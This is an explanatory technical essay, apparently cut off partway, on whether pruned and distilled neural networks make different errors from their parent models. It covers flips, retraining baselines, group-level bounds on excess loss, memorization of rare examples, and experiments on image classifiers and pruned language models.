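# Whether pruned and distilled neural networks fail in different ways from their originals, and how to test for it

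## Pruning, distillation and what it means to fail differently

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network turns inputs such as photographs or sentences into useful outputs. Large networks tend to outperform small ones, but they need more memory, energy and time to run, so engineers often make a smaller version of a network they already have. Pruning removes parts of the original network. Distillation trains a second, smaller network to reproduce the original's outputs. The original is called the parent and the smaller network the compressed model. In distillation, they are also called the teacher and the student.

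Developers mostly judge a compressed model by its average accuracy on a standard test. If the original model gets 90 percent of the questions right and the compressed one gets 89, they consider the compression a success. But the two models may get different questions wrong, or give different kinds of wrong answers. Anyone who has built checks around the original's known failures needs to know whether either is true before switching to the compressed model.

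### From scores to answers

An image classifier ends in a list of scores, one for each class it can name. Researchers call these scores logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

A language model works the same way, except that its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper from the French company Mistral, describes models with a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a single changed token alters the input to every later step. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators often use the model as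 a classifier by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers instead of having it generate text.

The margin is the gap between a model's scores for its first and second choices. It measures how close the decision was, which is lost when only the top answer is recorded. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) computes the margin from the probabilities without using the true label, so a network can have a wide margin and still be wrong. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) uses the same quantity for the candidate answers of language models.

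Compression slightly changes all of a network's probabilities, and the margin between the top two determines how large a shift would alter the answer. In a two-way choice at 51 to 49, moving slightly more than one percentage point to the other option reverses the answer, while at 90 to 10 it takes more than 40 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove more generally that two networks can answer an input differently only if the absolute differences between their probabilities, summed over all classes, exceed the smaller of the two margins.

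### Pruning

Setting a weight to zero effectively removes it, because zero times any input adds nothing to the next layer. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that pruning sets to zero. When Hooker, Courville and colleagues prune a network to a sparsity of 0.9 in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), one weight in ten remains.

Pruning methods differ in the size of the pieces they remove, which *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls granularity. Unstructured pruning can zero any individual weight. Semi-structured pruning follows a regular pattern that some chips can exploit, such as keeping exactly two weights in every four. Structured pruning removes whole components: channels within a layer, attention heads (the units through which a language model draws on earlier tokens), or entire layers. For the same share of parameters removed, fine-grained pruning usually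 preserves more of the parent's performance. But scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware, whereas structured pruning leaves a smaller network of the usual form.

Pruning methods also differ in how they choose which weights to delete. The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) compares that rule with "data-informed" ones, which run a small batch of inputs through the network and estimate how much each weight contributes. Wanda, a common method for language models, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the signal that reaches it. For example, suppose one weight is 0.5 and its signal is usually near 0.01, while another is 0.1 and its signal is usually near 10. Pruning by size deletes the second weight, but Wanda deletes the first because it scores 0.005 and the second scores 1.

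Wanda's choice looks clearly better if the sample is representative. But if the quiet signal becomes loud only for unusual inputs that the sample lacks, the score won't reflect the weight's importance for those inputs. The same problem can arise when pruning whole layers. Minitron-depth, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues test, selects the run of consecutive layers whose removal least hurts performance on validation data. *Ministral 3* uses a score that takes less compute, the ratio of the signal's size entering a layer to its size leaving. Both scores depend on the data that the engineers used.

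Some methods stop after pruning, or adjust the surviving weights only slightly. Liebenwein and colleagues instead prune, retrain with the original settings, and repeat until the network is as small as they want. Hooker and colleagues prune gradually while training from a random start, so their pruned networks have no fully trained original. They compare groups of pruned networks with groups of unpruned ones. Retraining can repair much of the damage from pruning, but it is also a second cause of change, because it alters the surviving weights and would alter them somewhat differently on another run.

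Studies of pruning and distillation often include quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. Quantization is included here only as a comparison.

### Distillation

A trained classifier assigns a probability to every class, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The ratios among the wrong answers carry information about how the network generalizes that is missing from an ordinary label ("BMW"). Their method trains the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities.

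Very small probabilities have almost no influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues first make the probabilities more even by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 98, 1.8 and 0.2 percent. At temperature 4 they become 63, 23 and 14 percent, and the order of the wrong answers now matters to the student's training.

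Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the quantity that the student's training minimizes as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{c} y_j \log \sigma_j(z_s)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = -\tau^2 \sum_{j=1}^{c} \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau}\right) \log \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_s}{\tau}\right)$$

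The symbols mean the following:

- $c$ is the number of classes, and $j$ runs over them.
- $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the student's and the teacher's lists of logits for one input.
- $\sigma_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$.
- $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other.
- $\tau$ is the temperature.
- $\alpha$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the true labels count.

The teacher term is smallest when the student's flattened probabilities equal the teacher's. A higher temperature scales down the term's effect on the student's weights by roughly $1/\tau^2$, and the factor $\tau^2$ offsets this. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

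The choice of $\alpha$ affects how a student fails. With $\alpha = 0$, the student is trained to match the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and a perfect student would repeat all of them. With a larger $\alpha$, the label term pulls the student away from the teacher on every input that the teacher gets wrong. Hinton and colleagues recommend a small label term because it helps accuracy. Stanton and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 because they want to know how well the student copies the teacher. They distinguish generalization, which is being right on new data, from fidelity, which is matching the teacher whether or not the teacher is right.

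A second way to distill a text model, used in Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), is to have the teacher generate complete outputs for the training inputs and then train the student on them as if they were ordinary data. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, contrasts this with the word-level method, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every token. Training on generated text requires no access to the teacher's probabilities, but the student's training data then contain only the words the teacher produced and no information about alternatives that were nearly as probable.

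Developers now often use both pruning and distillation on large language models. When training a small model from scratch would cost too much, they prune the parent and then train the pruned model with the parent as teacher (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, *UNICOMP*). Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, trained the result on the parent's probabilities, and repeated both steps to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion. *SlimQwen* (2026) applies pruning and distillation to an 80-billion-parameter model and compares one large cut with two smaller ones.

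In such a pipeline, "the parent" can be ambiguous. Mistral's pruned models take their weights from Mistral Small 3.1 and learn from its outputs during the main stage of training. In the later stage that teaches them to follow instructions, their teacher is Mistral Medium 3. A difference between a finished model and Mistral Small 3.1 may come from the pruning, the distillation, or the change of teacher.

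### Three meanings of "failing differently"

Suppose an image classifier labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly, and its ten mistakes all confuse rock crabs with fiddler crabs. After compression, it might make more errors of the same kind, confusing the two crabs fourteen times. It might still confuse them ten times but on different photographs, which would leave its accuracy unchanged. Or it might make a new kind of error, such as labelling crabs as lighthouses, which the original model never did.

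Accuracy alone can reveal the rise from ten mistakes to fourteen. It cannot reveal the exchange of one set of crab photographs for another. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, work out how much room equal accuracy leaves. If two models are each right on a share $a$ of the inputs, the share on which both are right can lie anywhere between $2a - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $a$. For two models that are each right on 90 of 100 inputs:

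| How the errors relate | Both right | Only the parent right | Only the compressed model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unrelated (expected count) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| No input in common | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The two middle columns count flips, which are answers that are right in one model and wrong in the other. The term comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta and colleagues. An input in the column "only the parent right" is a negative flip, which a user of the old model would notice as a breakage. In the middle row, unrelated errors overlap only slightly more than the minimum. This is why *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for the overlap expected by chance before treating shared errors as a sign that two systems work alike.

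A count of flips does not establish a new kind of error. That requires sorting the errors into kinds, and the result depends on how broad the categories are. "Mistook one animal for another" covers nearly every error, while with narrow enough categories every error is new. It is also hard to show that the parent never makes a given kind of error, because a parent that makes none in 1,000 trials could still make about three per 1,000 in the long run. Researchers do not always separate the claim that predictions flipped from the claim that a new kind of error appeared. Hooker and colleagues write of "selective forgetting", which suggests the loss of some particular ability, but their main measures are accuracy by class and disagreement on individual images.

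### Unfamiliar inputs and rare cases

Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. A drop from 90 to 50 percent accuracy on a class that makes up 1 percent of the test set lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Researchers call cases like these, which are part of the ordinary data but rare, the long tail.

Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or different conditions than the training data, though they may show common things. For example, a photograph of a Labrador in fog is out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs taken on clear days, while a sharp photograph of an unusual breed is a rare case. Liebenwein and colleagues produce out-of-distribution inputs by adding noise and by changing weather, contrast and brightness. Hooker and colleagues also use artificial corruptions, along with natural photographs that other researchers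 selected because classifiers get them wrong.

Differences are worth looking for in both places because retraining and distillation fit the compressed model to the right answers, or to the parent's answers, only on the inputs they use. Where those inputs are sparse, many different networks fit them equally well, and nothing in the procedure favors the one that behaves like the parent there.

### The retraining baseline

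Training is partly random because the weights start from random values, the data arrive in random order, and some processors do not repeat a calculation exactly even when engineers fix everything else. Two full-size networks that differ only in these random factors will disagree on some inputs, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues call churn. Churn is called the retraining baseline when it is used to judge the effects of compression.

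A compressed network's disagreements with its parent are evidence that compression changes how networks fail only if they exceed the disagreements between uncompressed networks from separate training runs. Suppose a pruned and retrained network disagrees with its parent on 6 inputs in 100, while two unpruned networks trained separately disagree on 7 in 100. The pruned network is then no further from its parent than an unpruned replacement would have been. The changed answers may still matter to people who relied on the original ones.

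Disagreement between a pruned network and its parent has to be measured in the same way as disagreement between two retrained networks. Two retrained networks might disagree on seven images scattered across classes, while a pruned network might disagree with its parent on six images that all belong to one class. The pruned network has fewer disagreements in total, but within that class it may far exceed the baseline. Hooker and colleagues train 30 networks at each level of sparsity, so that random differences between runs average out and any regular effect of pruning remains.

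Agreement between models needs a similar control, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 75 percent accuracy must agree with one of 95 percent accuracy on at least 70 percent of inputs, even if the two are unrelated. A model with 55 percent accuracy can agree with the 95 percent model on at most 60 percent of inputs. They therefore train a second student from an unrelated teacher and check whether the original student agrees with its own teacher more often than the second student does.

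For large language models, the full baseline is mostly unavailable, because few organizations will train one twice to see how the copies differ. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes for this purpose, but its largest models have 410 million parameters, and Mistral's parent model is nearly sixty times larger. Researchers therefore use weaker baselines. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, repeat only the last stage of training, starting each time from the same pretrained model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study of quantized models by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by a different software engine, a restart or a different batch. A compressed model can have more flips than this last baseline and still be closer to its parent than a retrained copy would be.

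## Mathematical accounts of which inputs are affected

The retraining baseline helps to judge whether compression changes more answers than chance would, but it doesn't explain which ones change. Several researchers have tried to derive that mathematically. Their results suggest that compression particularly affects groups the parent already handles badly, rare examples and, in language models, long generated answers. Most of the results on pruning leave out the training that often follows it, so they need checking against experiments.

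### Pruning and groups of inputs

A network's loss on an example is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the excess loss of a group as its average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. A group can be, for example, a class of images or people of one age.

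$$R(a) = J(\bar\theta; D_a) - J(\theta; D_a)$$

Here $D_a$ is the group's data, $\theta$ is the parent's list of weights and $\bar\theta$ is the same list after pruning, with zeros in place of the deleted weights. To relate $R(a)$ to properties of the parent, Tran and colleagues approximate the loss near $\theta$ by its slope and curvature, which is a second-order Taylor expansion. Writing $\Delta = \bar\theta - \theta$ for the change in the weights:

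$$R(a) \approx \Delta^\top g_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_a\,\Delta$$

The gradient $g_a$ is the slope of the group's loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H_a$ is a matrix that describes the curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights move. The first term is at most the length of $g_a$ times the length of $\Delta$. The second is at most half the largest eigenvalue of $H_a$, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, times the squared length of $\Delta$. This gives an upper bound:

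$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\|^2 + O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

Since $\Delta$ is the same for every group, the first two terms differ between groups only in the gradient and the curvature. Tran and colleagues link both to things an engineer can observe.

A group's size affects the length of its gradient. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient over the whole dataset is zero. If there are only two groups, their gradients weighted by size must cancel, so the smaller group has the longer gradient. A group of 200 examples has a gradient four times as long as that of a group of 800. The network's error also limits this length, which is at most the average, over the group's examples, of the error times the sensitivity of the network's output to the weights.

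The curvature depends on how close the inputs are to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches. For a two-class classifier that outputs a probability $p$, the bound on the curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the boundary ($p = 0.5$) and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$.

Take two invented groups, with a weight change of length 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
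| Number of examples | 800 | 200 |
| Length of gradient | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest curvature | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient term | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Curvature term | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound on excess loss | 0.175 | 0.70 |

Group B can lose less than group A even though its bound is four times as high, because the bound depends on the length of the weight change but not on its direction. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so to first order any change that raises one group's loss lowers the other's. Suppose pruning moves the weights in the direction that lowers B's loss fastest, and B's loss has almost no curvature in that direction. B's loss then falls by about 0.2, while A's rises by at least 0.05 if A's curvature there isn't negative.

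The result on group size also fails as a general rule when there are more than two groups. Suppose three groups have 500, 300 and 200 examples and, along a single weight, gradients of 0.6, −1 and 0. The sum weighted by group size is zero, as a minimum requires, yet the smallest group has a gradient of zero. Tran and colleagues prove the result for two groups, then test it on face photographs divided into nine age groups. They sampled three of the groups, one at a time, up to 20 times as often. With enough extra sampling, the chosen group's gradient became smaller than those of the other eight. This supports a tendency for larger groups to have smaller gradients, but doesn't show that they always do.

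The bound has other practical limits. The cancellation holds for training data, which a large network may fit so well that every group's gradient and curvature are close to zero, even if the groups differ sharply on new data. After heavy pruning, the cubic remainder may no longer be small. If engineers then retrain the network, the surviving weights change again to reduce the loss, and the bound does not describe which groups recover.

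The face-data results still fit the theory well. Tran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs, and deleted the smallest weights at various rates. The group labelled White, with 42 percent of the data, had high accuracy and a small gradient before pruning, and its accuracy held steady and even rose under heavy pruning. The group labelled Others, with 7 percent, began with lower accuracy and a larger gradient, and its accuracy fell sharply. But group size, error and closeness to the decision boundary mostly vary together in these data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Ethnicity also defined both the groups and the labels the network had to predict, so a pruned network that predicted "White" more often would produce much the same pattern.

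A speech experiment avoids that last problem because the model isn't predicting the speaker's group. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removes layers from Whisper, a speech recognition model, and measures its word error rate. Before pruning, the rate was 27.2 percent for Black speakers and 13.7 percent for Asian speakers. Removing two layers lowered the overall rate from 21.6 to 21.1 percent but raised the rate for Black speakers by 0.9 percentage points. Removing four layers raised the rates to 34.3 percent for Black speakers and 16.3 percent for Asian speakers. Tran and colleagues would expect this pattern. But when the same speakers were grouped by socioeconomic status, the gap held steady, and when they were grouped by age, it narrowed because the better-served group got worse.

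Some uneven damage may come from where a method deletes weights, which the length of $\Delta$ doesn't capture. In small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) attributes most of the class-specific damage to pruning each layer separately. That part can be removed, but a smaller part remains. Recall is the share of a class's members that the network finds. The paper cites a proof by Good and colleagues that pruning distorts recall even when all classes are equally common, so group size can't be the whole explanation.

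Tran and colleagues base their remedy on the bound. Ideally, training would equalize the gradients and curvatures of all groups, but computing these at every step is too slow. They instead require each group's loss to equal the overall loss, and apply this constraint before pruning, after it or both. In a small network tested across age groups at 90 percent pruning, applying it afterwards cut the gap between the best and worst groups from 13.4 to 5 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9 to 47.2 percent. At 70 percent pruning, the same procedure slightly widened the gap, from 15.2 to 16.3 points. The constraint does not use the parent's answers, so a fairer compressed model may disagree with its parent more often.

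### Rare examples and spare capacity

The long-tail account starts from a different question, which is why large networks memorize their training data at all. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, pictures each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species in many settings, a few of them common and most of them rare. A dataset will contain some of these subpopulations exactly once. If the network can't work out the label of such a photograph from the rest of the data, it can only get it right by memorizing it. Feldman defines the memorization value of example $i$ as the difference between two probabilities:

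$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

A training example's memorization value is the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that a network does so without having trained on it. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, with the rest of the data unchanged. If networks label a photograph correctly 95 percent of the time when they have trained on it and 15 percent of the time when they haven't, its memorization value is 0.8.

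Memorizing a one-off example is useful if more like it will turn up later, and useless if it is a freak. A single sighting doesn't reveal which it is, so the best strategy is to memorize both. Feldman proves that the expected error of any procedure is at least

$$\mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples not fitted}]$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest achievable error, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation given that the dataset contains exactly one example from it. In one calculation, Feldman takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the $i$-th most common proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points of error.

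Feldman treats compression as a cap on memorization and compares how much accuracy different groups lose under it. For groups with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations, capping memorization at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points when the group has 50,000 examples, and by 3.5 points when it has 10,000. With 50,000 examples but 25,000 subpopulations, the loss is 3.1 points. A large but varied group can therefore lose more accuracy than a smaller, uniform one, so group size alone doesn't predict the loss.

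In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and comparing those trained on a given example with those that weren't. About 32 percent of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. Removing these images from the training data lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

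Their most informative result comes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. Removing all these training images lowered overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Nearly the whole loss came from the 888 test images whose accuracy they had raised, where accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. The pairs of training and test images with the largest effects were mostly near-duplicates, which CIFAR-100 contains by accident. More than 80 percent of the pairs had smaller effects and usually showed similar things in separate photographs.

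Feldman and Zhang removed examples rather than weights, so the evidence for their prediction that pruning erases memorized examples first comes from other studies. The images that Hooker and colleagues call Pruning Identified Exemplars, on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagree, are often atypical. In medical images, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) finds that rare diseases suffer most across every dataset, architecture and pruning method it covers. The severity depends on the method, however. SNIP, which uses gradients to decide which weights to keep, preserves accuracy on individual diseases much better than deleting small or random weights. Networks with the same number of weights left have roughly the same room for memorization, so a shortage of capacity alone doesn't explain the difference, and which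 weights are removed also matters.

Some pruning methods might preserve memorized examples because of where the network stores them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorization of minority examples to a small set of neurons. Changing these neurons strongly affects accuracy on minority groups but barely affects it on the majority. Ranking neurons by magnitude is one way to find this set. If these neurons tend to have large weights, a rule that deletes the smallest weights first would leave them intact until late in pruning.

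Further training can also reverse the predicted effect. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) studies contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar internal representations. Temporarily switching off the neurons that encode a rare feature raises the loss on that feature, and the next update strengthens those neurons. This works because the neurons stay in the network and keep learning, whereas permanent pruning removes them.

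The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that it is uncertain how far the theory applies to ordinary datasets. Where many labels are wrong, memorizing them does harm, and a pruned network that forgot them could improve. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples helps networks handle new combinations of rare features. If so, forgetting those examples could also hurt performance on inputs that resemble no single training example.

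### Distillation and the teacher's uncertain answers

Distillation can pass on a teacher's biases. *PCoreSet* (2025) proves this for teachers whose predictions cluster around a few biased centers. The student's predictions also cluster, and their centers shift further toward the true labels the more the training uses those labels.

Stanton and colleagues measured large average gaps between students and teachers in practice. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) examined these gaps one input at a time, comparing the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the teacher's top class. In all 18 image settings, students tended to give this class even less probability than the teacher did on test images where the teacher was already unsure. The pattern appeared even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so lack of capacity can't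 explain it. It also appeared on the training images in 13 of the 18 settings, although the students had trained to match the teacher on those images.

Results on text were less consistent. Students often became more confident where the teacher was already confident, and Nagarajan and colleagues found no clear pattern in four settings with different architectures.

The images on which students were less confident than the teacher were roughly those that at least one of the two models got wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that these images resemble several classes at once. Students corrected some of the teacher's mistakes but also made new ones.

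Part of the gap on test images may be a selection effect. The comparison uses the class that the teacher scored highest, so any other network would tend to score that class lower, especially when the teacher's top two scores were close. When Nagarajan and colleagues compared probabilities for the true class instead, the gap on test images shrank and in many settings almost vanished. Plotting two separately trained teachers against each other would show how much of the original gap comes from distillation.

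Their explanation is that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. They prove this for linear regression, where the data can be split into independent directions of variation, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures its strength. After training for a time $T$, the teacher has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$ of what there is to learn along a direction. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, where the weak patterns are already faint, and after its own training time $t$ it has learned

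$$(1 - e^{-\lambda t})(1 - e^{-\lambda T})$$

Suppose a strong direction has $\lambda = 1$, a weak one has $\lambda = 0.1$, and both models train for 3 units of time. The teacher learns 95 percent of the strong pattern and 26 percent of the weak one, while the student learns 90 percent and 7 percent. A teacher stopped early, at 90 percent of the strong pattern, would still have learned 21 percent of the weak one, so the student is not equivalent to a teacher stopped early. More generally, the theorem states that whenever the two models have learned a strong direction equally well, the student has learned less of every weaker one.

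To link this to the networks' confidence, Nagarajan and colleagues replaced the labels of 20 percent of the CIFAR-100 training images with wrong ones, which networks fit mainly through weak patterns. As the theory predicts, the teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and the student's was even lower. The student's test accuracy was 72.7 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for the teacher, which had the same architecture.

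The long-tail account suggests that this benefit has a drawback. A rare but correct example can look just like a mislabelled one, so a student that discards weak patterns might lose both. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that distillation can hurt when the teacher hasn't fitted its own training data. On CIFAR-100, a student whose teacher had fitted only half of the training set did worse than the same network trained on ordinary labels. They suggest that such a teacher hasn't yet learned some important directions, and that distillation weakens these further.

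The linear theory can't be complete. It predicts that with unlimited training both fractions reach 1 and the gap disappears, but in Nagarajan and colleagues' real networks the gap persisted after training for about twice as long. The students may need far more training, or they may have reached a point where small weight changes no longer improve their match to the teacher.

In more recent theory, too, departing from the teacher can help a student. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves that when a teacher does much worse on new data than on its training data, the student's own gap can be much smaller only if the student diverges further from the teacher. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of linear regression in which no teacher can improve on the true labels when examples outnumber parameters, but a well-chosen teacher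 can when parameters outnumber examples. These results concern average error, so they don't identify the inputs on which a student will depart from its teacher.

### Why pruned language models fail at generation

Pruned language models often keep their scores on multiple-choice tests and fail when they have to write an answer. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention layers, or eight of the feed-forward layers that process each token separately, from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

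| Model | Multiple choice (average score) | Generation (average score) | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Without 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| Without 8 feed-forward layers | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Pruning can produce new kinds of failure. The full version of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 72 when asked how many clips someone sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. With eight of its attention layers removed, the model produced a jumble of names, symbols and digits.

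He and colleagues trace the effect of pruning through three stages. The network first computes an internal representation $h$ of the text so far, which they call the embedding. A matrix turns this into logits, $z = Wh$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p$. They measure change at each stage by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. When they removed one layer at a time, the embeddings and logits mostly kept their direction, but the probabilities often changed a lot.

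A Taylor expansion shows what the change in the probabilities depends on. If pruning changes the logits by $\Delta z$ and the new probabilities are $q$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The left side is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $T$ is the temperature. The variance weights each token by its probability in the parent. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only uneven changes affect the divergence. For two tokens at 50 percent each, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.04. At temperature 1, the divergence is about 0.02, and the probabilities become roughly 60 and 40 percent.

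The formula for cosine similarity between probabilities is almost the same as the one for logits, except that it weights each token by its squared probability, so the most probable tokens dominate. The logit formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so a shift in a few of the most probable tokens barely changes the similarity.

He et al. conclude that softmax amplifies the damage from pruning and so destabilizes generation. That can't be the full explanation, because softmax never changes the order of the tokens. Software that always picks the most probable token would write the same text from the logits as from the probabilities. Pruning changes that text only if it shifts the leading logits by enough to overcome the margin between them.

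Their account of multiple choice is more convincing. A multiple-choice test compares only a few option tokens, such as A to D, at a single step. In most of their examples, these tokens were not among the model's most probable ones, and their probabilities shifted less than those of the most probable tokens. The order of the option tokens often stayed the same. Guessing also contributes to the contrast, since it earns about 25 percent on a four-option question and almost nothing on a written answer. But guessing can't explain why the multiple-choice average didn't fall at all when the eight attention layers were removed.

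Errors can also build up during generation. Both models start from the same prompt, and He and colleagues found that the models' outputs were much more similar at the first step than later. Once the models generate different tokens, each continues from a different text. The pruned model also reuses its altered representations of earlier tokens. Even without this feedback, a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step would leave about 13 percent of 200-token answers without a serious error.

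The approximations assume a small change within one layer, and they don't hold at the first and last layers. He and colleagues studied only pruning without further training, so their results don't show whether models that are pruned and then distilled, as Mistral's are, fail in the same way. In their comparison, quantization changed the logits much less than pruning did and left the probabilities almost unchanged in the early steps of generation.

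## Experiments on pruned image classifiers

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train dozens of copies and compare the effects of pruning with a retraining baseline. Three early studies seem to contradict one another. Hooker and colleagues found that the damage from pruning is concentrated in certain classes and images. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks behave much like their originals but perform worse on corrupted images. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, found that some pruned networks perform better on corrupted images than unpruned ones do. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things.

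### Which classes and images pruning affects

Hooker and colleagues used three image datasets: ImageNet, with 1,000 classes; CIFAR-10, with ten classes of small photographs; and CelebA, with celebrity faces that the network classifies as blond or not blond. While training the 30 networks for each level of sparsity, they removed the smallest weights in steps. Removed weights kept receiving updates, so a weight could return if training made it large again.

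They then checked whether each class lost more or less accuracy than the network as a whole. For every network $k$ and class $c$, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class:

$$s_k^c = \beta_k^c - \beta_k^M$$

The researchers compared the 30 differences from pruned networks with the 30 from unpruned ones using Welch's t-test, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the scatter within each group. They counted a class as affected if the p-value was 0.05 or less, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear at most one time in twenty if pruning made no difference to the class.

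For single images they used a vote. An image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE, if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. The true label plays no part, so the method also works on unlabelled images. These are the results for ImageNet's 50,000 test images, with three kinds of quantization for comparison:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | PIEs |
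|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights (float16) | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90 percent sparsity, overall accuracy fell by only 4 points, but accuracy on 637 classes shifted relative to the average. Some classes gained, though Hooker and colleagues report that the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

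The smaller numbers in the table are weaker evidence of an effect. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes should pass the test even if pruning does nothing, and Hooker and colleagues don't correct for this. At 30 percent sparsity, most of the 68 affected classes could be false alarms. At 90 percent, chance would explain no more than about 50 of the 637. On CIFAR-10, pruning had almost no effect on individual classes. One of the ten passed the test at 30 and at 50 percent sparsity, none at 70 and two at 90. Hooker and colleagues suspect that a network with only ten classes to learn has more weights than it needs.

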